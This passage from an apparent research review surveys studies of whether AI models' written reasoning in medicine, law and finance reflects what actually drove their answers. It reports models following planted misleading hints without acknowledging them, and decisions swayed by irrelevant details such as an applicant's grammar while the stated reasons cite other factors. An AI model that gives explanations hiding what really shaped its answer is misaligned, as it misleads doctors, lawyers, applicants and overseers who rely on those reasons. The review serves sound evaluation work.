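The researchers' question about the baby with silver hair shows why so few answers changed. The model cited the baby's "recurrent bacterial infections", the silver hair, and unusual white blood cells. After the researchers removed the first phrase, the question still included the other two findings and the baby's several hospital stays for bacterial infections, so a good doctor would probably have made the same diagnosis. The 10% shows that a single phrase seldom decides an exam question, but the other 90% of the cited evidence may still have played a part.

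Afolabi and colleagues also found that removals "rescued" wrong answers at a higher rate than they damaged right ones (31% versus 5% for GPT-5). They took this as a sign that the stated reasons were often not the real ones. However, the rescue rates are based on very few cases, because GPT-5 had answered only 8 questions wrongly, Claude 14 and Gemini 11. Afolabi and colleagues also don't report rerunning the unedited questions. A model that gets a question wrong is often unsure of the answer, so it might have answered differently on a second attempt anyway.

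Across all 100 questions, the removals did more harm than good. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 92% to 90%, Gemini's from 89% to 84% and Claude's from 86% to 78%. (The paper's main text gives a fall of only one point for Claude, but its damage and rescue rates imply about eight.)

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models, most of them open, on 150 MedQA questions. Removing a concept the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time overall, 21.2% when the original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that several findings usually support a correct diagnosis, while a wrong one may depend on a single misreading.

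Their results suggest that the 23.3% is partly noise. They also had GPT-4o-mini reword the questions without changing the facts. In three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a cited concept did. For GLM-4.7, rewording changed the answer 30% of the time, and removing a concept changed it 28% of the time.

The stated reasons also varied. When a model answered the same question ten times, its lists of key concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14% on average, depending on the model. Some of this variation may be the same concept under different names. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports that models' reasoning chains also differed between clinically similar cases, and that measuring accuracy doesn't reveal this. A doctor who reads one chain may therefore be seeing one of several explanations the model could have written for the same answer.

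### Following bad advice

Hint tests give clearer evidence of undisclosed factors because the tester knows what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question saying that one wrong option was correct. GPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Their accuracy fell to 26%, 20% and 13% respectively.

Claude's explanations acknowledged the wrong hint in 51 of the 100 cases, while GPT-5's and Gemini's never did. These acknowledgments could have warned a doctor, but Claude chose the hinted option about 80% of the time whether or not it acknowledged the hint.

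The two zeros may be slightly too low, because the software searched only for certain phrases containing the word "hint". The models gave their reasons in two to four sentences alongside the answer, separate from the hidden chains that GPT-5 and Gemini write first. Young found that open models disclosed hints far more often in their chains than in their final answers, so GPT-5 and Gemini may have disclosed them more often in their hidden chains.

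*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with seven kinds of misleading hint. When a hint changed the answer, GPT-4o acknowledged the hint roughly 20% to 30% of the time, while QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, did so up to 84% of the time. GPT-4o was more accurate without hints, at 82.8% against 78.2%, so a hospital choosing between the two by exam score would have picked the one that disclosed less. The researchers left o4-mini-high out of this comparison because it often declined to write out its reasoning.

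The kind of hint mattered too. When a hint encouraged the model to be consistent with an earlier response, the average acknowledgement rate was below 10%. This could cause trouble in hospitals, where a model may find its own earlier note in the patient's record. If that note is wrong, a later chain might present the same diagnosis as a fresh conclusion. However, Ji and colleagues found that this kind of hint rarely changed the answer, which limits the harm.

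Newer models seem less easily misled by where the correct answers appear in earlier examples. Afolabi and colleagues put the correct answer at B in three solved examples, then asked a question whose correct answer was elsewhere. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, whereas the older models that Turpin and colleagues tested often followed such patterns. The order of the options can still affect some models' answers. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the options, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 38.5%. That is a surprisingly large drop, and they didn't check whether it occurs in other models.

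### Right answers that don't depend on the evidence

Two studies tested models' answers rather than their reasoning chains, but they affect how much a doctor should infer from a plausible explanation. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of the altered questions. A model that had worked out the original answer should have chosen the new option, because the original was missing.

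All six models did worse. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, declined the least. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57, while Llama-3.3-70B went from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar patterns. Some of the decline may reflect a tendency to avoid choosing "none of the other answers", which a model could have even if it reasoned well about the patient.

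In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) digitally erased lesions from scans, X-rays and colonoscopy images, then asked more recent models questions such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" Nine commercial models still reported the finding in 41.1% to 61.6% of the images from which it had been erased. As a control, the researchers made an edit of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact, to make sure that models weren't reacting only to signs of editing.

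An imperfect erasure might leave part of the lesion visible, so specialists checked a sample of 36 erasures. On the 20 they accepted, the nine models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time. On a separate set of images, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon reported between 31.5% and 42.3% of the erased lesions. None of the nine models reported a finding on a blank image, so they were using the picture, but they often relied on something in it other than the lesion.

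If a model described a polyp in one of the erased images, a doctor could see that it wasn't there. Ordinary images that do contain a polyp are harder to judge. If the model says there is a polyp and describes it correctly, a doctor can confirm the description against the image, but that check won't show whether the model would have given the same answer without the polyp.

### What the ratings by doctors and laypeople can show

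Afolabi and colleagues also had 5 physicians and 10 laypeople rate the three models' replies to 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians gave GPT-5 an average of 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. The laypeople's average ratings for trustworthiness were much closer together, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83. Laypeople tended to trust Gemini's replies more when physicians rated them more accurate, but for GPT-5's replies the two ratings were almost unrelated.

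This suggests that patients may miss differences in quality that doctors notice. The conclusion is tentative because the groups were small, the laypeople averaged about 25 years old, and the raters within each group agreed only moderately.

The paper presents the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians could judge only whether a reply was accurate, complete and logical. They couldn't tell what had produced it. The replies they saw were short, and the prompt had told the models to leave out unnecessary detail. Nobody changed a fact in a post to see whether the reply and its reasons would change too.

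### What exam questions leave out

Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that models do well on multiple-choice questions from specialty exams but worse on complex medical reasoning. Jiang and colleagues cite research by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real cases. An exam question gives the relevant facts and lists the possible answers, but in a clinic somebody has to gather the facts and think of the possibilities, and there may be several defensible plans.

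A new test result in a patient's record may overturn last year's diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues found no existing test of whether a model recognizes that a later entry replaces an earlier one. A reasoning chain could quote the old diagnosis accurately, with its date and page, and so be fully traceable but out of date.

A multiple-choice answer doesn't show how certain the model is. Jiang and colleagues describe a study of 1,200 clinical documents in which models preserved the original level of certainty less than half the time. Some turned a "possible" finding into a definite one. If that happened in a reasoning chain, a doctor might order treatment when another test was needed, but the model would still get the exam question right if it chose the correct letter.

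Multiple-choice questions also make omissions hard to detect, because the options indicate what to consider. In another study that Jiang and colleagues cite, clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios and listed what a good response should contain. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes requirements but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those most important for safety. Every step in such a response might be true, so a reviewer who checked only the steps could miss an omitted warning.

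Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that tested whether stated reasons caused the answer. Their search either predated or missed two others, by Xu and colleagues and by Bolla and colleagues. All three studies used exam questions, and none tested chains that models wrote about a patient's full record.

A hospital could adapt the method by changing a kidney test result from three visits ago, asking the model for a new treatment plan, and checking whether both the drug doses and the stated reasons changed. Scoring the results would take more work than comparing answer letters, because two plans can recommend the same care in different words or differ only in one dangerous dose. Doctors would have to decide which differences mattered, preferably before they saw the model's reasons.

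## What have tests of legal reasoning chains found?

When a model cites a statute or an earlier case, a lawyer can ask whether the authority exists, whether it supports the point, and whether the verdict depended on it. The lawyer can answer the first two questions by looking the authority up in a legal database, but answering the third requires an experiment. The experiments so far suggest that models usually name the right authority when told to name one, whether or not a different authority would have changed the verdict.

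### Does the authority exist?

Models still invent cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked the more than 8,000 citations they produced. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or its name belonged to a different case. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which gives lawyers more to check. Liu and colleagues have identified over 1,000 court filings that contain false citations.

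Models do much worse when they must recall from memory the cases a particular court cited. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) described the disputes from 1,000 real US opinions to 21 models without search tools, and scored each model on how many of the court's cited cases it could name. None scored above 7 out of 100. When they failed at tasks of this kind, 20 of the 21 models still named specific cases more than 94% of the time. Some of those cases may have been real and relevant, since only the court's own citations counted as correct.

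The same models scored between 67 and 96 when they had to judge whether a given case was the right one and correct it if not. Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model, scored highest, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70, so the test may not measure legal knowledge very well.

### Does it support the point?

A real case cited for something it doesn't contain is harder to catch. In one US lawsuit, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show exactly what the defamatory statement was. The case exists, but Liu and colleagues report that it contains nothing on that point. The kind of database search that *TRUST* proposes would find the case and might well accept the citation.

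Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI systems look for them. GPT-5, with access to search tools, caught 83.2% of the misstated holdings (a holding is what a court decided on a point of law). But across all types of error, only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors. Errors are probably rarer in ordinary briefs than in this test, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags in ordinary use.

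Models that check citations are especially likely to accept a wrong one when the cited authority deals with the right legal topic but makes a different point. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), leading models accepted 40% to 63% of such citations. A lawyer who has a second model check the first one's citations therefore still needs to read the cases.

### Swapping Article 8 for Article 3

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested whether models' verdicts depend on the authorities they name. The researchers prompted seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to reason step by step, name the authority they relied on, and finish with a verdict. They then changed the authority, kept the facts the same, and ran each model again.

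In an example they made up to illustrate the method, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. The test would go like this:

1. The model reads the facts and decides whether they violate Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It should find a violation.
2. The model reads the same facts again and decides whether they violate Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. It should find no violation.
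3. The tester compares the two verdicts.

If the model finds a violation only under Article 8, its verdict depended on the article. If it finds a violation under both articles, it may have judged that the prison behaved badly and then opened its reasoning with whichever article was in the question. Each chain would name the right article, so a reader who saw only one couldn't tell whether the article had affected the verdict.

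Sadhu and colleagues ran versions of this test on four collections, normally with 30 cases per model. Depending on the model and the collection, the chains named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of cases. The prompt had told the models to name one, so these figures mostly measure how well they followed instructions. The verdicts changed less consistently:

| Collection | What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed | Verdicts that changed when the correct answers differed |
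|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | The article of the Convention | 31.0% to 65.5% | 21.4% to 53.3% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | The area of law, such as criminal procedure | 30.0% to 76.7% | 33.3% to 66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements (ContractNLI) | The obligation to look for | 43.3% to 50.0% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| US precedents (CaseHOLD) | The name of the cited case | 0.0% to 21.7% | Does not apply |

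The Supreme Court test is the furthest from applying a legal authority, because the task is only to classify whether an opinion is mainly about a given area of law.

### When the verdict should stay the same

As in the medical tests, an unchanged answer can be correct. Police who search a home with a proper warrant and treat everyone in it decently have probably violated neither Article 8 nor Article 3. If guards read a prisoner's letters and beat the prisoner, a court might find that they violated both.

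In the contract data, the correct answers differed in only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would have changed its answer 40% of the time, slightly less often than these models did. Qwen3-8B changed 13 answers (43.3%), but only eight of these were among the 12 that should have changed. The overall rate doesn't show that the model missed four necessary changes and made five unnecessary ones.

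Sadhu and colleagues therefore drew further samples of human rights cases and Supreme Court opinions in which the correct answers always differed. A model that applied each article correctly would have changed every verdict. On the human rights cases, the five models in this test changed 21.4% to 53.3% of their verdicts.

Ordinary legal mistakes, such as considering Article 3 carefully but wrongly concluding that the prison had violated it, may explain some of these failures, but probably not the whole gap. Qwen3-8B was right in 88.9% of the human rights cases it answered in the main sample. If it had been equally accurate about both articles, and its errors had been independent, its verdicts would have differed in about 80% of the cases where they should have (0.889² + 0.111²). They differed in 48.1%. The cases in the new sample may have been harder, but only much harder cases would account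 for a difference that large.

The article did have some influence. Across five models, switching the question from Article 8 to Article 3 changed 31.0% to 58.6% of verdicts, while rewording the Article 8 question without changing its meaning changed 13.8% to 23.3%. Sadhu and colleagues also tried a placeholder authority with no legal force. It changed more verdicts than Article 3 did for both Qwen models, which they treat as a sign that the models may react to any change in the prompt. But a model should find no violation of an article that doesn't exist, so some of those changes were correct.

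### When a case name is redundant

The CaseHOLD figures are the weakest evidence against the models, although they look the worst. Each question contains an excerpt from a US court decision that cites a precedent, with the precedent's holding removed. The model chooses the missing holding from five options. The researchers replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else.

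The correct holding is still the same, and the rest of the excerpt often gives enough information to find it, so even a lawyer who had never heard of the precedent might choose correctly. The medical question about the baby with silver hair had the same problem. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show whether the model ignored the name or just didn't need it. To find out whether a verdict depends on a precedent, a tester has to change what the precedent decided.

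### How much can 30 cases show?

Thirty cases per model are too few to compare models precisely. Qwen3-8B changed 33.3% of its verdicts in the main human rights test, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.8% to 51.9%. Sadhu and colleagues compared each pair of six models on both court collections, and only one of the 30 differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

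The tests also don't cover the large commercial models that law firms are likely to use. The biggest model tested, Llama-3.3-70B, changed 76.7% of its verdicts on the Supreme Court opinions, more than any other model, but 40% on the human rights cases, which was not unusual. A model trained for legal reasoning did no better overall than the general ones.

The models nearly always named the authority, including when their verdicts failed to follow it. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from the name about whether the verdict depended on that authority. This conclusion doesn't require precise percentages.

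Sadhu and colleagues also looked for early commitment by estimating, from the model's internal numbers, which verdict it favored at the end of each sentence. They found no human rights case in which the verdict settled before the model named the article. But the test could hardly have detected such a case, because the models typically named the article in their first sentence and the first measurement came at the end of that sentence.

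### What legal readers find in the reasoning

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 predict the outcome of recent freedom of expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The court applies a four-step test to these cases, asking whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether the state had a legitimate aim, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared the model's written analysis of 22 cases with the court's own.

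GPT-5.4 included the four steps almost every time, even when the prompt didn't describe them. The students rated the completeness of its analyses at an average of 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, depending on the prompt. Raina and colleagues call the analyses "structurally complete but substantively shallow". That seems harsh given the students' ratings, but the researchers' close reading of particular cases supports it better than the ratings do.

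One case, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. In one analysis, GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" finding the interference unlawful. That finding would have decided the case, but the model went on to the remaining steps as if the case were still open. It also relied on a Turkish court's ruling that a higher court later overturned. It missed the practical point that persuaded the European court, that prison staff couldn't reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages. However, the facts given to the model didn't mention that the parties had agreed the interference had a legal basis.

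These analyses were traceable. Every paragraph number that GPT-5.4 cited was real, so checking that the references existed would have revealed no errors. The model also found 81% to 86% of the available facts that the court had relied on.

The quality of the reasoning was also a poor guide to whether the prediction was right. Reasoning behind correct predictions had an average completeness score of 4.27, compared with 4.20 for incorrect ones. This is weak evidence, because few predictions were wrong and most scores were close to the maximum. GPT-5.4 was right in 77% to 82% of cases, but always predicting a violation would have been right in 77%.

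Legally trained readers don't always agree about good reasoning. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which two law graduates read pairs of arguments and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, compared with the roughly 90 expected if both had chosen at random.

Using models as graders doesn't solve this problem. Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rate the same analyses. The three models' completeness scores agreed with one another more than the students' did, but correlated only weakly with the students' average (between 0.16 and 0.33). The students' disagreements limit how high these correlations could be. Still, the result is reason for caution about studies such as the one by Chu and colleagues, which relied on GPT-4o to rate explanations in finance and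 law.

Like the physicians who rated medical replies, the students couldn't judge faithfulness. Before writing each analysis, GPT-5.4 produced hidden reasoning that was usually longer than the analysis, and OpenAI's summary of that reasoning was often empty.

### Explanations that a lawyer rejects

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, studied explanations that were meant to be faithful but made little sense to a lawyer. They used LEGAL-BERT, a small model that predicts whether the European court will find a violation but doesn't write reasons. Two programs, MaRC and ISR, picked out the fragments of each case that seemed to produce the prediction. A legal expert read the fragments from ten cases and judged whether they supported finding a violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

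ISR's fragments failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were scraps such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates. Yet MaRC did well on two measures of faithfulness. LEGAL-BERT's confidence in its prediction stayed fairly high when it was given only MaRC's fragments, and dropped sharply when the researchers removed them.

If those fragments did produce the predictions, the expert's rejection shows that the model was predicting violations from patterns that no court would accept as reasons. But MaRC may have selected fragments that didn't produce the predictions. On another test of faithfulness, ISR scored higher than MaRC, and neither scored highest. Also, one expert judged ten cases, and the fragments were pieces of the input, so the result doesn't show that lawyers would reject a written reasoning chain.

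### Thirty-one judges and GPT-4o

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago changed what the precedent decided, which the CaseHOLD test did not do. They repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on law students. The participants in each version decided the same appeal, by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes.

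The experiment varied the precedent, which was legally relevant, and the commander's character, which was not. Half of the participants read a precedent that supported the conviction, and the other half read one that supported overturning it. The commander was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant one who had ridiculed the tribunal.

The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant commander, while the precedent had no clear effect on their decisions. Their written reasons gave the opposite impression, since none mentioned sympathy and 61% cited precedent. The size of these effects is very uncertain because there were only 31 judges.

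GPT-4o's reasons fitted its rulings better, at least on precedent and the commander's character. It cited precedent in 99% of its reasons, and over 100 runs it was about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent favored overturning it. The commander's character made no significant difference to its rulings.

Three of the judges overturned the conviction after giving reasons for upholding it, whereas none of GPT-4o's rulings contradicted its reasons. The judges had only an hour, so they may have recorded the wrong decision by mistake. Anyone who read those three opinions could have spotted the contradiction, but the influence of sympathy appeared only when the researchers compared judges who had read about different defendants.

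GPT-4o's reasons became less reliable when Posner and Saran changed its instructions. When they told it to take sympathy into account, neither the precedent nor the commander's character had a significant effect on its rulings, but it still cited precedent in 89% of its reasons. They also told it to apply each of five legal philosophies to the case in which the commander was remorseful and the precedent supported conviction. It upheld the conviction every time. As a "legal realist", it defended the conviction by citing the practical and social consequences of the law.

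In another version, GPT-4o took the role of a legal scholar and judged whether the trial court had been right. The commander's character significantly affected its answers, but its reasons didn't mention sympathy. His character was therefore an undisclosed factor, like the postcode in the loan case. Oddly, the paper describes GPT-4o as more willing to endorse the conviction of the remorseful commander, the reverse of the judges' tendency.

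Some other models, including Llama 4 Scout and, at one setting, GPT-4.1, responded to the commander's character without special instructions, but Gemini 3 Pro did not. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the signs of remorse because it worked from summaries of the longest documents. That explanation doesn't fit their own account of the experiment, because they report that the signs appeared only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

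They considered training a model on published opinions to decide more like a judge, but doubted that this would teach it to consider sympathy, since the judges never wrote about it. If such a model did learn to match the judges' rulings, its reasons would probably leave out sympathy too.

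## What have tests in credit, financial analysis and auditing found?

A reasoning chain in finance has to show different things for different tasks. In a calculation, it has to show the right value at each step. For a refused loan applicant, it has to show what caused the refusal, and for an auditor, it has to show evidence that supports the conclusion. Researchers have built detailed tests of calculation, and several studies compare the reasons given for credit decisions with measurements of what influenced them. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether reasoning chains are faithful in auditing.

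### Calculations

*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models get the steps of a financial calculation right as well as the answer. The researchers wrote five templates for each of 58 topics. Each template is a short program that fills a question with random amounts, then calculates each intermediate figure and the final answer. The random amounts make it unlikely that a model has seen the exact problem before. The easiest templates take about two steps and the hardest about four. The researchers generated ten problems from each template, 2,900 in all, and tested 26 models. One model answered only a sample because it was so expensive to run.

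Arabov (2026), in *RusFinChain*, used the same method for Russian finance, with 172 topics. In one problem, an investor called Mikhail puts away 50,000 rubles for two years at 7.5% a year, compounded quarterly:

1. The quarterly rate is 0.075 ÷ 4 = 0.01875.
2. The number of quarters is 4 × 2 = 8.
3. The final amount is 50,000 × 1.01875⁸ = 58,011.08 rubles.

Arabov's paper gives the last figure as 58,123.45, about 112 rubles too high, although it describes the problems as guaranteed to be mathematically sound. A correct answer would still pass despite the mistake, because both benchmarks accept any final answer within 5% of the reference answer.

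Xie and colleagues took the 5% tolerance from auditing, where smaller errors often count as immaterial. But auditors compare an error with a figure such as a company's yearly earnings, and 5% is too loose for one customer's savings. A bank could underpay Mikhail by 2,500 rubles and still pass. A model could also pass after compounding the interest once a year instead of quarterly, which gives 57,781.25 rubles.

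Scoring the steps would catch that second mistake, because the model would have written a rate of 0.075 and two periods. The scoring software pairs the model's steps with the reference steps in order and allows for extra or merged ones. A step earns credit only if its figure is within 5% of the reference figure, and it earns more if the wording is also similar. The steps make up 90% of the total score and the final answer 10%.

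GPT-5 got 82.0% of the final answers right but scored 66.6 out of 100 overall. A correct solution loses points if it is worded differently, so the gap doesn't mean that many right answers followed wrong steps. DeepSeek-R1 got 29.0% of the answers right, compared with 84.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The test's limit of 4,096 tokens may have cut off R1's long chains, or the software may have misread them. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

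Arabov tested eight small open models. They averaged 0.65 on a measure of how well their steps matched the reference, but only 29.4% of their final answers were right, and only 8.0% on loan problems. Arabov calls this a "reasoning gap", but arithmetic errors could account for much of it. A model that found Mikhail's quarterly rate and the number of quarters, then miscalculated the power, would get two of three steps right but the final answer wrong. The test also accepted errors of up to 15% in the steps.

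The step scores used by Xie and colleagues measure correctness, though the researchers describe them as a measure of faithfulness. A model could arrive at 58,011.08 in its internal computation and then write three textbook steps that lead there. When financial experts rated 100 solutions, good reasoning and right answers had a correlation above 0.94. The two would also be correlated if the model settled on the answer first and wrote steps to fit.

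A tester could check whether the answer came from the steps by changing 0.01875 to 0.02 in the model's chain and letting the model continue from there. A model that used the written rate would get 58,582.97. One that still got 58,011.08 either took the rate from the question again or never needed the step. Neither benchmark includes this test.

### Explaining another model's score

Many lenders make decisions with a conventional scoring model, which turns figures such as income and debt into a probability of default. A language model that had no part in the decision can then write the explanation. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that tells a refused applicant that a credit score of 580 contributed −0.35 to the decision, an income of $28,000 −0.25 and debts of $10,000 −0.15.

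Figures like these usually come from a method called SHAP. It switches an applicant's details one at a time from typical values to the real ones, in many different orders, and averages how much each detail changes the score. Wells Fargo's method for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices works in much the same way. A tester can use these measurements to check whether the language model's explanation matches what moved the score.

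In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two scoring models on 39,239 past loans with 24 factors each. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. For 500 loans, the researchers gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the measured ranking of the factors and asked them to repeat it. The only mistake in 3,000 attempts was writing "months" instead of "years" in the name of a factor about missed payments in the past two years. The test was easy because the language models only had to copy a list of names, without writing sentences or stating whether a factor had raised or lowered the risk.

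The results were very different when the models had to name the four most important factors without seeing the ranking. They still saw the application, the predicted probability of default and the loan's outcome. Picking four of the 24 factors at random would get 16.7% right on average.

| Scoring model | Correct factors, no examples | Correct factors, two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.4% to 19.9% | 18.2% to 51.5% |
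| XGBoost | 10.2% to 23.3% | 20.4% to 38.3% |

Claude and Gemini did worse than chance on the logistic regression when they had no examples. They probably named factors that usually matter in lending, while this scoring model gave most weight to others. Two examples helped more with the logistic regression, perhaps because it applies the same weights to every applicant. A lender that asks a language model to explain a score but doesn't supply the measurements will therefore get reasons that sound sensible but are mostly not the real ones.

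Supplying the measurements doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation either. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) tested Phi-2, a small, old language model with 2.7 billion parameters. They gave it the four most influential factors for a loan application and whether each raised or lowered the risk. The applicant was a 34-year-old renter who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The scoring system predicted a 94% chance of default.

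The size of the loan was by far the most important factor, but it was missing from Phi-2's explanation. The explanation attributed the loan's risk to the applicant's age, income, housing and business plans. According to the measurements, the age, income and business plans lowered the risk.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that Phi-2 followed common assumptions about credit instead of the data. That could explain what it wrote about age and the venture, but not its remark about income, because people usually assume that a high income lowers the risk, and the measurements showed the same.

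This was one explanation by one weak model, and Pratama and Tseng are clear that it gives no failure rate. But it does show that a careful prompt is not enough. They propose three automatic checks:

- Every factor in the explanation was among those supplied.
- The explanation gives each factor the right direction.
- The most important factor appears.

Phi-2's explanation would have failed all three checks. Software can run them in moments, so a lender has little reason to skip them, even with a much better model.

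However, the reliability of these checks depends on the measurements. Pratama and Tseng also used LIME, which fits a simple formula to the scoring system's results for slightly altered copies of an application. SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important factors overall, but LIME's top factor ranked eleventh under SHAP.

An accurate ranking of inputs can still leave out something the applicant needs to know. In this scoring system, a previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs because the lender's own loan grade already took it into account. An explanation that cited the grade would be faithful to the system, but it would give an applicant whose credit record wrongly listed a default no reason to check that record.

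### When the language model makes the decision

When a language model decides on a loan application, the reasons it gives are claims about its own behavior. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a case similar to the postcode example. A dental hygienist who earned $55,816 a year and had a credit score of 584 asked to borrow $3,064. The model approved the application when it was written in flawless English, citing low debts and a stable profession. When the researchers added grammatical errors but left the finances unchanged, the model refused, writing that the credit score was "simply too low to approve the loan".

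The credit score was the same both times, and the quoted reasoning never mentions the applicant's English. But a single pair of decisions could differ by chance.

Other irrelevant details can also affect a model's decisions. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) measured which parts of a loan application influenced several language models' decisions. On a set of US loans, the loan's identification number influenced most decisions. A bank could hardly justify rejecting an applicant because of that number. The researchers didn't compare these influences with the models' stated reasons.

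In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested whether four small open models correctly described how different factors affected their predictions of bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licenses. They used SHAP on 250 cases from each dataset to find out whether higher values of each factor raised a model's prediction, lowered it or made little difference. Then they asked the model which of these effects the factor would have.

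The models' answers matched the measurements for 25% to 57% of the factors on average, depending on the model and the prompt. Random guessing would match about 33%. On loan repayment, the range was 25% to 67%, but there were only 12 factors, so each one changes the result by about eight percentage points.

These models were also poor at making the predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they averaged between 0.53 and 0.64, so some of the measured influences may be mostly noise. The prompt was also ambiguous. It asked whether a factor's "impact" on the task was positive, neutral or negative, and a model might take "positive" to mean good for the borrower or useful for the prediction.

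The more serious limitation is that AlMarri and colleagues asked about each factor in a separate prompt that didn't include an applicant. Their results suggest that small models are bad at describing their general tendencies. The chain a model writes while deciding on a particular loan could be more or less faithful than those descriptions.

### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Most of these studies treat SHAP as the truth about what influenced a decision. But Shanklin and colleagues show that reasonable measures of faithfulness can disagree about which explanation is best, even when everyone knows exactly how the scoring model behaves. They compare three measures:

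- Sufficiency asks how much of the score remains if only the factors named in the explanation are present.
- Comprehensiveness asks how much the score falls if those factors are removed.
- Infidelity asks how far the importance given to each factor differs from the actual change in the score when that factor changes.

Their example has four unnamed factors, which could be an applicant's debts, late payments, short employment and recent credit inquiries. Together they produce a risk score of 20. Removing only one factor lowers the score by 12 if it is the debts, 3 if it is the late payments, 2 if it is the short employment and 1 if it is the recent inquiries.

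Suppose three explanations each assign an importance to all four factors, and each notice to the applicant names the top two:

| Factors named | Importance given to debts, late payments, employment, inquiries | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score with only the named factors (higher is better) | Fall in score without them (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts, late payments | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
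| Late payments, employment | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| Employment, inquiries | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 6 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first gets every individual effect exactly right, so its infidelity is zero. But the debts affect the score mostly in combination with the other factors. With only debts and late payments present, the score is 1, so the first explanation does worst on sufficiency. Removing employment and inquiries together also leaves a score of 1, so the third explanation does best on comprehensiveness.

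The numbers are invented to prove that such conflicts are possible, and they don't show how often real lenders would meet them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the three measures is correct, because an explanation can make different claims. "Your debts and late payments" could mean that the refusal depended on those factors, or that those factors alone would have been enough to cause it. A lender has to decide which claim it is making before anyone can test it. Their argument is about lists of factors, but a written chain is just as ambiguous if it cites an applicant's debts as a reason without stating whether they were necessary or sufficient for the refusal.

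Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of adverse action notices determines which approved applicant to use for comparison, but not how to rank factors that act together. Splitting a joint effect can leave an important factor off the notice, as it did with credit history and credit use. Testing one factor at a time can also fail, because if either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place and the test gives neither any weight.

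### True reasons that don't help the applicant

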